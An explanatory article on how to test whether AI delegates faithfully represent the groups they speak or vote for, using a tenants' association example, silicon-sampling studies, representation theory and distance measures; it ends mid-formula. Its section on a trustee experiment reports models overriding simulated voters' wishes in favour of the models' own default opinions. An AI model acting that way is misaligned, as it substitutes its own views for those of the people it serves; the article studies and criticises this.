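# Testing whether AI delegates faithfully represent the groups they speak for

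## What is an AI delegate for a group?

An AI delegate is a language model that speaks, votes or negotiates for people who are not present. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from a large body of human writing to reply to text with text. People mostly use these programs for themselves, to draft a letter or understand a contract. A delegate addresses someone else, such as a landlord or the official who counts a company's votes, and the people it speaks for, called its constituency, must live with the result. Most constituencies contain subgroups, whose members share a trait such as age or religion and may want quite different things from the rest.

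The case for AI delegates is that people have limited attention. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) begins with small investors, who have a stake in hundreds of company votes a year but little reason to read up on any of them. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy for their part of a fund, 2 percent of those eligible did so. By September 2026, Vanguard (2026) counted more than half a million participants, a more than sixfold rise, but they still choose a ready-made policy rather than judge each proposal. Fulay and colleagues propose giving every investor a language model that would judge each proposal based on that investor's views.

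A hypothetical tenants' association has 1,000 members, 850 of working age and 150 pensioners. It has to bargain with its landlord over rent, repairs and a lift. Few members have time for the talks, so the committee considers sending an AI delegate.

### From the members to a binding deal

The committee must first give the model information about the members, such as a survey, the minutes of old meetings, or just a description of who lives in the building. The model uses this to form a position, for instance that the association will accept a higher rent if the lift comes first. It then states the position, casts a vote, or trades offers with the landlord over several rounds. Once someone signs the agreement, it binds all 1,000 members, including those who would have refused it.

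Fulay and colleagues write the middle of this process as a formula for a mutual fund. An investor $i$ who has put in the sum $s_i$ holds the fraction $v_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$ of the fund's votes. The model receives $x_i$, a record of that investor's preferences, along with the text of a proposal $p_k$, and returns $\pi_i(x_i, p_k)$, the probability that the investor would approve. The fund's estimate of support is the weighted sum

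$$\sum_i v_i \, \pi_i(x_i, p_k).$$

The fund must make two choices about this sum. The first is whether to round each probability to a yes or no before adding. If the model gives every investor a 60 percent chance of approving, the total is 60 percent support without rounding and 100 percent with it, so rounding removes all the disagreement. The second is whether to split the fund's shares in proportion to the estimate or cast them all with the majority. The tenants can't split their decision this way, because a lift is either built or not.

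A constituency can bind its delegate with a mandate, which is the set of positions, priorities and limits it gives the delegate. The tenants might rule out any deal without a lift, whatever the landlord offers on rent. Predicting members' preferences well does not give a delegate permission to act for them, as Low and Duys acknowledge about their own work in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026).

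### Three ways to inform a delegate

The simplest method is a persona prompt, an instruction that tells a model to answer as a described person or group. The committee could write, "You are a retired bus driver of 74 who lives on the fourth floor," and ask about the lift. It needs only the membership list to write this prompt. The rest of the answer comes from what the model learned in training about similar people, who may not resemble the actual driver. A researcher who writes many such prompts and collects the answers has a silicon sample, a set of simulated respondents that stands in for a survey. The model default is what the model answers when it is told nothing about whom it represents. If the persona prompt produces the same answer as the default on every question, it probably has very little effect.

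A second method puts real evidence into the prompt, either survey answers or an interview transcript. When the evidence comes from one real person and the model is meant to answer as that person would, the result is a digital twin. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking open questions alongside multiple-choice ones, because a member's reasons carry over to new proposals better than multiple-choice answers do. They expect long interviews to give more accurate predictions, but these take more of the member's time. That matters for the tenants, who wanted a delegate because they were short of time.

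The third method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on examples of members' answers or votes, which changes the model itself rather than the prompt. Fulay and colleagues expect this to raise accuracy on familiar questions but warn that it may narrow the range of questions the model handles well. A delegate trained only on environmental votes may do badly on executive pay. A delegate trained on the association's records could have the same weakness if members have voted ten times on repairs and never on a lift.

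A test has to check different things depending on the method. With a persona prompt, it has to check whether the model's general picture of pensioners fits these 150. With an interview in the prompt, it has to check whether the model ignores the interview. A pensioner may have said that she would rather have cheap rent than a lift, and the model may still answer that she wants the lift, because pensioners usually do. This is stereotyping, which means inferring a member's views from group traits when better information about that member is available.

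### One delegate each, or one for everybody

A delegate for one person is the simplest kind to check, because that person can look at what it did. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week trial in which the company's model Claude bought, sold and haggled for employees in an office marketplace. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 people took part with 100 dollars each in gift cards, and that Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style.

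A group can also use one such delegate per member, or 1,000 for the tenants, and combine their votes by a rule. Or it can use a single delegate that receives information about everyone and produces one position. All of these differ from a tool that helps people in the room agree. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) calls such a tool a mediator and contrasts it with the representatives on its own public platform, which take part in a discussion while their users are away.

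Online organizations have tried giving sets of delegates real votes. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), members hold digital tokens and use them to vote on proposals. In September 2024, Arbitrum DAO lent the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year to a pool run by a project called Event Horizon, hoping to draw in members who owned few tokens. Event Horizon later turned to AI voting. Its *Agentic governance* describes a design in which each voter answers questions about preferences and appetite for risk, an agent learns from the answers, and the voter can preview the agent's vote and step in.

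Some in the DAO questioned whether the trial's mandate covered AI voting. By May 2025 the pool was the DAO's 19th-largest delegate, and L2BEAT, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, asked members to approve the change to AI voting and to consider cutting the loan to 100,000 tokens or ending it. L2BEAT had voted for the original scheme and liked the new direction, but members had never approved the change. Event Horizon supported the proposal. In the discussion, one participant complained that nobody knew how the agents reached their decisions, what values guided them or where to find their voting record, but added that the pool had done the DAO no harm. Another voter chose to wind the scheme down because the original mandate did not cover AI. The discussion hardly touched on whether the agents voted as their users would have, and outsiders could not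 have checked this without a voting record.

Such agents are still uncommon. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of blockchain projects, found 10 that describe agents taking part in governance and 23 that use "governance" to mean only that a token carries voting rights.

In Colombia, Gaitana IA ran for Congress as a single AI delegate, standing for the Indigenous seat in the elections of 8 March 2026. Two humans were on the register because Colombian law allows only human candidates. Gaitana IA lost, with fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2 percent of the total for that seat (Acosta, 2026, *‘Gaitana IA’*). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*, the system was to summarize each bill in a few simple pictures for the Zenu community. Members would answer yes or no, and whichever answer passed 50 percent would decide the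 vote. In this design the model does not have to guess what anyone thinks. However, it does choose which facts go into the pictures, and it can vote against the wishes of 49 percent of the members.

### Advice on shareholder votes

In finance, the technology is past the trial stage, although the tool in use is only partly a delegate. Shareholders vote each year on directors, pay and other proposals. Fund managers cast most of these votes for their clients, and many buy advice from two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm told clients that it would replace such advisers with an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, for votes at US companies. Banking Dive, citing part of the client memo, reported that the tool would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, and a spokesperson said the switch would be complete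 within the first quarter. According to Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers, which leaves people responsible for the vote.

The memo promises votes "solely in clients' best interests", and J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) commits the firm to its clients' best long-term interests. A manager can meet that standard without asking any clients for their views. In a January 2026 speech, Brian Daly, who directs the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, similarly described an AI agent that would measure hundreds of company proposals against "your expressed values" (printed in full in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, 2026). He was speaking to investment advisers, so the values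 are the adviser's, and savers appear only as people the adviser has a duty to serve. Daly also said that people need to review the output and that AI should not replace human judgment.

One experiment suggests how much depends on who writes those values down. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, written after the JPMorgan news, a political scientist gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, the model agreed with ISS on over 90 percent of them. Small changes in wording, such as stressing "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value", noticeably changed how often it agreed. The sample was small, and the experiment measured agreement with an advisory firm's record, not with what any shareholder wanted.

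### Right on average, wrong about the pensioners

Suppose the tenants' landlord offers a lower rent if the association gives up the lift. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every working-age member would accept and every pensioner would refuse. A delegate that answers "accept" for everybody would score 85 percent, because it agrees with 850 of the 1,000 members, even though it is wrong about every pensioner.

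Researchers use scores of this kind. *DAO-AI* (2025) scores an AI voter by taking the share of voting power that agreed with the AI's recommendation on each proposal, then averaging over all proposals. A second version counts voters instead of tokens. The test then compares the AI's token score with that of a typical human voter. On yes-or-no questions, a delegate gets the highest possible score by always siding with the majority, even if it ignores every minority. The score is a sensible measure of how well a delegate predicts a DAO's decisions, but it cannot show that the delegate represents the whole membership.

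The trouble does not depend on subgroups voting as blocks. Let $e_w$ be the delegate's error, in percentage points, when it estimates support for the lift among working-age members, and $e_p$ its error for pensioners. Its error for the whole association is

$$0.85\,e_w + 0.15\,e_p.$$

If the delegate underestimates pensioners' support by 20 points and is right about everyone else, its estimate of overall support is 3 points too low, which most people would attribute to ordinary survey noise. If it underestimates pensioners' support by 17 points and overestimates everyone else's by 3, the errors cancel and the overall estimate is correct.

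### Where errors enter

Errors can first enter through the source data. If the committee surveys members through an app and few pensioners reply, the record is skewed before the model uses it. The committee can catch this by checking the replies against the membership list. With a persona prompt, the source is the model's training text, which the committee cannot inspect.

Good data can still produce a bad model of the group. The delegate may show less disagreement among pensioners than there is, which is called flattening. It may also produce a caricature, exaggerating what sets a group apart at the expense of everything else its members think. For example, it might present pensioners as concerned only about the lift when they also worry about damp. To find such faults, a tester asks the model questions that members have already answered, keeps their answers out of the prompt, and compares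 the model's answers with the members' answers, which serve as the human benchmark. The tester has to make this comparison separately for each subgroup.

The delegate also has to choose a position. It might predict all 1,000 members' survey answers correctly and still propose a deal that sacrifices the lift, because a single position has to leave something out. Its accuracy on the survey doesn't show whether the lift was the right thing to sacrifice. The members have to see the position and say whether they could accept it.

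Debate also creates a risk of drift, which is when a delegate's position moves during an interaction away from the views its members hold or would come to hold. For example, the landlord's agent may argue that a lift would mean a year of building work, and the delegate may concede. Some members might have conceded too, so a fair test involves presenting the same argument to real members and measuring how far their views move.

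When negotiating, a delegate can state everyone's opinions correctly and still give up the lift for too little in return. Testing for this requires knowing how much extra rent a pensioner would pay to have the lift and how much a working-age member would, which an ordinary opinion survey doesn't measure.

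## What would count as faithful representation?

Before the tenants can test a delegate, they have to agree on what a good one would do. It might resemble them, vote as they would, or win them the best deal available even if most of them would have voted against it. Political theorists have long argued over the same choice for human representatives. Much of the modern debate starts from *The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967), which distinguishes four views of what representing means. Each view has its own way of judging a representative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Representation*.

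On the descriptive view, a representative should accurately resemble the people represented. On the substantive view, a representative acts for people, and the results should serve their interests. On the symbolic view, representation depends on whether people accept the representative as standing for them. The formalistic view covers authorization, meaning how the representative got the position, and accountability, meaning whether people can punish or remove a representative who ignores them. It sets no standard for the representative's conduct, so a committee could run a flawless vote and still appoint a delegate who represents it badly.

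These standards conflict. Pitkin thought that resemblance leaves no room for accountability, presumably because people can answer for what they do but not for whom they look like. Resemblance is also hard to achieve. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Similarly, a tenants' delegate that speaks well for pensioners on the top floor may speak badly for those on the ground floor, who would never use the lift. Any representative of many people leaves something out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what is left out as a separate component of representation.

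### Wishes or interests

In political theory, a delegate is a representative who follows people's expressed wishes, while a trustee follows his or her own judgment about what is best. The term "AI delegate" is broader and covers systems built to work either way.

The classic case for the trustee comes from Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave in November 1774 on winning a seat in Parliament. The city's other new member had favored binding instructions from voters. Burke replied that voters' wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up to please them. His main argument was that instructions settle the matter before the debate, so the people who decide haven't heard the arguments. The tenants would have this problem if they ordered their delegate to refuse any deal without a lift, and the landlord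 then produced a surveyor's report that the building could not carry one.

Another part of Burke's argument fits the tenants badly. He described Parliament as an assembly with one interest, that of the whole nation, rather than "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". Talks between tenants and a landlord are much closer to such a congress, and a delegate that gave the landlord's interests the same weight as the tenants' would be failing at its job. Burke's idea works better inside the association, where the delegate has to consider pensioners and working-age members together.

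Burke's voters could also get rid of him. According to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, by 1780 he had angered them so much that he could not win, and he withdrew from the poll.

Pitkin argued that a representative should act in people's interest while staying responsive to them. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that she would judge representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's wishes. A tester could apply this to an AI delegate by listing each point where it departed from the members' stated views and asking the members whether they accept its reasons.

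It is hard to know what people's interests are. Theorists have not agreed on a definition that researchers could measure, so political scientists have mostly studied expressed preferences instead. AI researchers have done the same, usually scoring a model on how well it reproduces survey answers or votes. This treats the model as a delegate in the narrow sense, though no one has argued that it should be one.

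### What happens when a model acts as trustee

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models then cast each voter's vote on ten contested proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as restricting carbon emissions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all now several generations old.

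In the delegate condition, a model simply predicted the voter's choice. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for the voter, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote. One version asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. If $u_{y,t}$ is the score for voting yes in period $t$, the total is

$$U_y(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t\, u_{y,t},$$

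with a matching total for no, and the trustee votes for whichever is larger. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts.

Suppose a model scores the lift for a 45-year-old tenant at 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 over the six periods, and scores having no lift at 50 in every period. The lift's scores rise because the tenant pays for it now and needs it later. With $\alpha = 1$, yes wins by 330 to 300. With $\alpha = 0.5$, no wins by about 98 to 77. The estimates are the same in both cases, so whoever picks $\alpha$ decides the vote.

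The other version collected only two scores per option, short-term and long-term, and combined them as $\alpha u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha) u_{\text{long}}$. The paper treats $\alpha = 1$ as the long-term end of its scale, which fits the first formula but not this one, so the printed weights are probably reversed.

To see where the trustees' judgment came from, Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's default on every proposal. On the contested proposals, votes moved toward that default when the model acted as a long-term trustee:

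| Model or group of profiles | Agreement with model default, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

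Support for more immigration among the imaginary voters, for example, rose from 59 percent to 92 percent. The model's defaults leaned liberal, so Republican profiles shifted the most. This kind of trustee represents people fairly well if they already agree with the model, but it overrides many of those who don't.

On the proposals with expert consensus, trustees mostly moved toward the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues present this as the benefit that comes with the bias. However, every model's default already matched the experts on all five proposals, so a trustee that just fell back on its default would have produced the same gain. The experiment can't separate good judgment from the model's own opinion, which would require questions on which the default is wrong. In one exception, GPT-4o mini's agreement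 with experts on tariffs fell from 64 percent to 3, and the team found that its answers depended on the proposal's wording.

The study shows that the two instructions produce quite different votes from the same profile. Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustee had served them better. The tenants would have to choose between the two instructions before running any test, because a good trustee will sometimes fail a test of how well it predicts their votes.

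### Same words, same effects or same outcome

Unlike a voter, who acts once, a delegate in a negotiation speaks several times, and each statement changes what the others say next. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) worked out what faithfulness could mean in that setting. They compare a group of real people with the same group after models have replaced some or all of its members, and ask when the two count as equivalent.

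In their notation, a situation $x$ is everything that has happened so far, and $u$ is what the participants say in that situation. The real group's behavior is $\pi^*(u \mid x)$, the probability that its participants say $u$ in situation $x$, and $\tilde\pi$ is the behavior of the group that includes models. A mechanism $\tau$ is the procedure that turns what participants say into the next situation, such as a chair who redrafts a proposal after hearing comments. After the last round, each participant gets a payoff from the outcome $\omega$.

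The most obvious requirement is identical behavior:

$$\tilde\pi(u \mid x) = \pi^*(u \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } u.$$

Jarrett and colleagues think it is too strong to require that the model be a clone, as likely as the person to say any given thing, because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. If a tenant writes in capitals and misspells "damp", a delegate that reports the damp politely has still represented her.

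They also call it too weak, because no model is the perfect clone that would pass any test. A tester can only check, one situation at a time, that the model's statements are close to the person's, and small differences can grow over several rounds. If a delegate sounds slightly less worried about damp than its tenant, the chair may drop damp from the next draft, and later discussion may never return to it.

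A looser requirement is identical effect at each step. Let $Q$ be any way of putting a value on a situation and what people say in it. For a given behavior $\pi$, the expected value one step later is

$$(\mathbb{B}_{\pi,\tau}Q)(x,u) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \tau(\cdot \mid x,u)}\; \mathbb{E}_{u' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\; Q(x',u').$$

The mechanism produces a new situation $x'$, the group responds with $u'$, and $Q$ scores the result. The two groups are equivalent if they get the same score from every starting point, for every mechanism and every $Q$ under consideration. But if a tester allows every conceivable mechanism and every $Q$, the requirement again amounts to cloning, because some $Q$ will score details as minor as spelling.

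Jarrett and colleagues prefer to require that each participant's expected payoff from the final outcome be the same, even if the models say different things along the way. They prove that every clone meets the step-by-step requirement and that anything meeting the step-by-step requirement also meets the payoff requirement. The reverse fails whenever part of what people say has no effect on payoffs. Their proof uses a substitute that copies the content of a person's statements but always delivers it in one fixed style. This substitute isn't a clone, but everyone still has the same expected payoff.

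Real models will miss exact equality, so the team also defines a score for how far they miss it. Let $g$ be a rule that turns the outcome $\omega$ into a payoff for each participant, and let $V_{\tau,g}(\pi)$ be the list of expected payoffs when a group with behavior $\pi$ goes through mechanism $\tau$. The score is then

$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi) = \max_{\tau,\,g}\; \mathcal{L}\big(V_{\tau,g}(\pi^*),\; V_{\tau,g}(\tilde\pi)\big).$$

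The formula uses $\mathcal{L}$ to measure the gap between the list for the real people and the list for the group that includes models. The score is the largest gap over all the mechanisms and payoff functions that the tester considers. Despite the score's name, lower is better, and zero means full equivalence.

### Replacing people in a search for consensus

The same team then tried this on data from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people read a political question and wrote their opinions. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. Participants never saw each other's comments.

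The models replaced people only at the critique stage. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained the models on 1,332 discussions and tested them on the other 330, which had 462 participants. Neither these participants nor the questions they discussed appeared in the training data. For each participant, the model received the draft statement, the person's real opinion on the question, and the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. This is easier than speaking for someone who has said nothing about the issue.

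One tested participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model's critique included that worry, while the fine-tuned small model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. Fine-tuning and larger size both generally improved the critiques. Among small models, the person's other opinions and critiques helped far more than a demographic profile, and adding the profile to these changed very little. The tenants' membership list would therefore be a poor substitute for asking members what they think.

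The team then fed the models' critiques to the mediator and compared the revised statements with those that the real critiques had produced. Models without fine-tuning clearly lowered the payoffs, while fine-tuned models lowered them little or not at all, even when models replaced everyone in the group.

A separate model with 1 billion parameters produced these payoffs by predicting how much each participant would agree with each statement. The participants never saw the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement would be the most solid basis for such a test. The formula also requires a search for the worst case, but the experiment used one mediator and one payoff model, so it estimated the gap in only one setting.

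When the team replaced just one person's critique, the result changed fairly little whichever model wrote it. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that stand out from the rest. A mechanism like that is troubling for minorities, because a delegate can misstate a lone dissenter's view and still pass if the dissenter would have been ignored anyway. Payoff equivalence compares what the delegate achieves with what the person would have achieved under the existing procedure. If that procedure is unfair to pensioners, a delegate can meet the standard by getting them the same unfair result.

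### How an average can hide a loss

Exact payoff equivalence protects every individual from an expected loss because the payoffs form a list with one entry per person. That protection disappears once a tester combines the payoffs into a single number, as Jarrett and colleagues did when they averaged the difference in payoffs over the people whom models had replaced.

Imagine that the tenants could have negotiated a deal worth 60 points out of 100 to every member. Their delegate instead brings back a deal worth 66 to each working-age member and 26 to each pensioner. The average is

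$$0.85 \times 66 + 0.15 \times 26 = 60,$$

exactly as before, although every pensioner has lost 34 points. Ignoring plus and minus signs would reveal an average change of 10.2 points, but not who gained and who lost. A test of bargaining therefore needs separate figures for each subgroup, just as a survey test does.

Such losses can follow a pattern. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyze a mathematical model of two people who each send an AI representative. The position that a representative takes is, on average,

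$$\lambda\,\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\mu,$$

where $\theta$ is what its member wants, $\mu$ is the AI's prior assumption about people in general, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. The joint decision is the average of the two positions.

Suppose a working-age tenant wants 10 percent of the building budget spent on the lift and a pensioner wants 50. If they met in person and split the difference, they would settle on 30. If the AI assumes 10 and $\lambda$ is one half for both, the working-age tenant's representative still asks for 10, but the pensioner's asks for only 30. They settle on 20, which is better for the working-age tenant than the in-person result and worse for the pensioner. Chen and colleagues prove that the pair's total loss, measured in squared distances, is never smaller than with direct participation, but that one member can still gain. In their model,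 revealing preferences takes effort, and a member who is close enough to the AI's assumption does best by revealing nothing, so the work of correcting the AI falls on those furthest from its assumption.

Political scientists have long measured how well representatives' positions match citizens' positions, which they call congruence. Golder and Stramski (2010), in *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions*, found that countries with proportional elections have more representative legislatures than countries with majoritarian elections, but their governments are not substantively closer to the citizens. A legislature can contain many views, while a government has to settle on a policy. For the tenants, this means that 1,000 individual delegates could mirror the membership perfectly and still agree on a deal no closer to what members want.

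The choice of measure also affects the answer. Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017), in *A New Measure of Congruence*, object that older measures throw away information, depend on arbitrary ways of grouping the data and compare people on only one dimension. The tenants care about at least three: rent, repairs and the lift. Lupu and colleagues propose the Earth Mover's Distance, the least effort needed to turn one spread of opinions into another.

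Simulated tenants can match the real association's overall spread of opinion perfectly and still have the wrong people holding each opinion. Suppose all 150 pensioners want the lift and nobody else does. A simulation in which 150 working-age members want it, and no pensioner does, would show exactly the same overall support. A tester would notice the swap only by comparing the real pensioners with the simulated ones.

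### Accuracy and authority

Even a delegate that passed all these tests would not have the right to speak for anyone, because that authority has to come from the people represented. Someone who knows her brother well enough to predict his vote every time is still not allowed to cast it for him.

The danger is that an audience may not wait for the group to choose its representative. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, studies people who speak for a group although nobody elected or formally chose them, and argues that audiences make them representatives by treating them as such. Her main example is Booker T. Washington, who spoke in Atlanta in 1895 and offered white Southerners concessions on behalf of Black Americans, even pledging their patience and help. The governor of Georgia introduced him as a representative of his race, and two later presidents consulted him as one.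 A landlord could likewise find it convenient to treat a chatbot's agreement as the tenants'.

Salkin later proposed a test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for when an audience may treat someone as a group's voice. The audience should first conclude that it is reasonable to think the person knows enough to speak for the group and is willing to, and that the group has authorized the person or would do so. It should also have answered any standing reason against doing so. Accuracy tests mainly address the knowledge requirement. They might support a guess that the group would authorize the delegate, but members can want someone else to speak for them even if the delegate knows their views perfectly.

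The best reply to this objection is that some groups have no elected representatives, and refusing every unauthorized one may leave them with no representation at all. This reply does not depend on accuracy creating authority. Salkin argues that unelected representatives of oppressed and marginalized groups can act permissibly if they accept duties to consult the group, be open about what they do, welcome criticism, tolerate dissent, and advance the group's aims in public. When these duties conflict, those toward the group's own members normally come first. Members could not enforce such duties against an AI delegate, so the people who run it would have to take them on.

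How much authority a delegate needs also depends on its use. Jarrett and colleagues built their models to simulate discussions and improve decision procedures before real people use them, and they do not advocate using the models in place of human accountability. A committee needs no one's permission to ask a model what pensioners might object to if it then asks the pensioners themselves, but it does need permission to let the model sign on their behalf.

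The tenants are well placed to give formal authorization, which Salkin points out is easier for a group with a clear membership. Their association has a list of its 1,000 members, who can vote to appoint a delegate, limit its mandate and dismiss it. The threat of dismissal may have little effect on a model, but it could matter to the company that sells the model. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, argues that it is often better to put effort into choosing a representative who already shares the group's aims than into punishing a bad one afterwards. The tenants can make that choice by testing a delegate before they appoint it.

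If an association's 850 working-age members vote for a delegate and its 150 pensioners oppose it, the delegate has the association's authority, but the pensioners still have good reason to ask how accurately it represents them.

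## How closely do simulated groups match real survey answers?

Since 2022, researchers have compared silicon samples with real people's answers to national surveys. The simulated groups sometimes come close to the real average answer, especially on questions that are polled often, but they usually show far less disagreement than real groups. In a recent Korean test, they were no better than chance at predicting which of two groups favored a policy more.

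### From a profile to a predicted distribution

Silicon sampling starts with a list of people's traits, such as age, sex, education and religion, usually taken from an existing survey. The researcher turns each person's traits into a persona prompt, adds a survey question with its answer options, and records the model's answer. The researcher then counts the answers for the whole list. If 60 of 150 simulated pensioners choose "strongly agree", the predicted share for that answer is 40 percent. The shares for all the answer options make up the predicted distribution.

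Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method to deal with a flaw in the training text, which is that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the population. Let $b$ be a profile and $V$ an answer. The method estimates the share of the population that gives the answer as

$$P(V) = \sum_b P(V \mid b)\,P(b).$$

The share of people with each profile, $P(b)$, comes from a real survey or membership list. Only $P(V \mid b)$, the chance that someone with that profile gives the answer, comes from the model. In the tenants' association, the list shows that 85 percent of members are working-age and 15 percent are pensioners. If the model predicts that 40 percent of working-age members and 90 percent of pensioners want the lift, the estimate for the association is $0.85 \times 40 + 0.15 \times 90 = 47.5$ percent. But if only 60 percent of pensioners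 actually want it, the model's prediction for them is 30 points too high, and correct weights don't fix that error.

A researcher can also skip the simulated people and ask the model directly what percentage of pensioners would choose each answer. The two methods can give very different results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used seven distributions to test a model trained to follow instructions, and the model gave the same answer in over 94 percent of calls. Suppose a model correctly states that 60 percent of pensioners want the lift. If it gives the most likely answer each time someone asks it to speak as a pensioner, 100 percent of the simulated pensioners will want the lift. A delegate that speaks as one typical member could have this fault even if it passed a test that asked for percentages.

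### The first studies

Argyle and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, had what they called algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in real groups. In one test, they gave GPT-3 the profiles of real survey participants and had it list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as the participants had done. They then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without knowing who or what had written them. The judges thought that 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists came from humans.

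A list can look human without resembling what that particular group would write, so Argyle and colleagues set further criteria. For example, readers should be able to infer the writer's background from the text, and the links between background, attitudes and behavior should match those in human data. They reported evidence that the model met these criteria in American politics, including in how people voted. They did not think the model could simulate a specific individual, and they proposed using silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for a study with people.

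Later work was less encouraging. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people on 1,498 Pew Research Center questions, according to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). The models' opinions did not closely match those of American demographic groups. Telling a model which group to speak for had only a weak effect, according to the summary in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026).

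In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) assigned personas with demographic and political traits to ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and asked how they felt about various social and political groups. The simulated answers varied less than real people's answers, and the same prompt could produce noticeably different results a few months later.

A simulated group can give consistent answers that are still inaccurate. In *Consistently Wrong*, Jahn, Klinke and colleagues (2026) repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples came to reproduce their own earlier results well, but did not reproduce the human results equally well. If a committee runs its AI delegate twice and gets the same answer, that is therefore very little evidence that the answer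 represents its members.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the tenants' committee asks whether members would accept a rent rise in return for a lift, on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly). It also asks the delegate to predict the pensioners' answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Delegate's prediction | 0% | 5% | 10% | 35% | 50% |
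| Pensioners, running total | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 100% |
| Delegate, running total | 0% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance is another name for the Earth Mover's Distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with $K$ evenly spaced answers, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals $F_P$ and $F_Q$:

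$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|.$$

The distance here is $0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.8$. The pensioners' answers would have to move an average of 0.8 scale points toward "certainly" to match the prediction. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4.

In this example the distance equals the difference between the two averages, 3.5 for the pensioners and 4.3 for the delegate, because all of the delegate's errors are in the same direction. A delegate that put half the pensioners at 3 and half at 4 would have the correct average, but its distance would still be 0.7 because it leaves out everyone with a strong view.

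The Wasserstein distance needs answers that have an order. If the question is which repair should come first, damp is not "further" from broken windows than from a faulty boiler, so a tester can use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares that the two distributions give to answer $k$, and $m_k$ the average of the two. The distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}},$$

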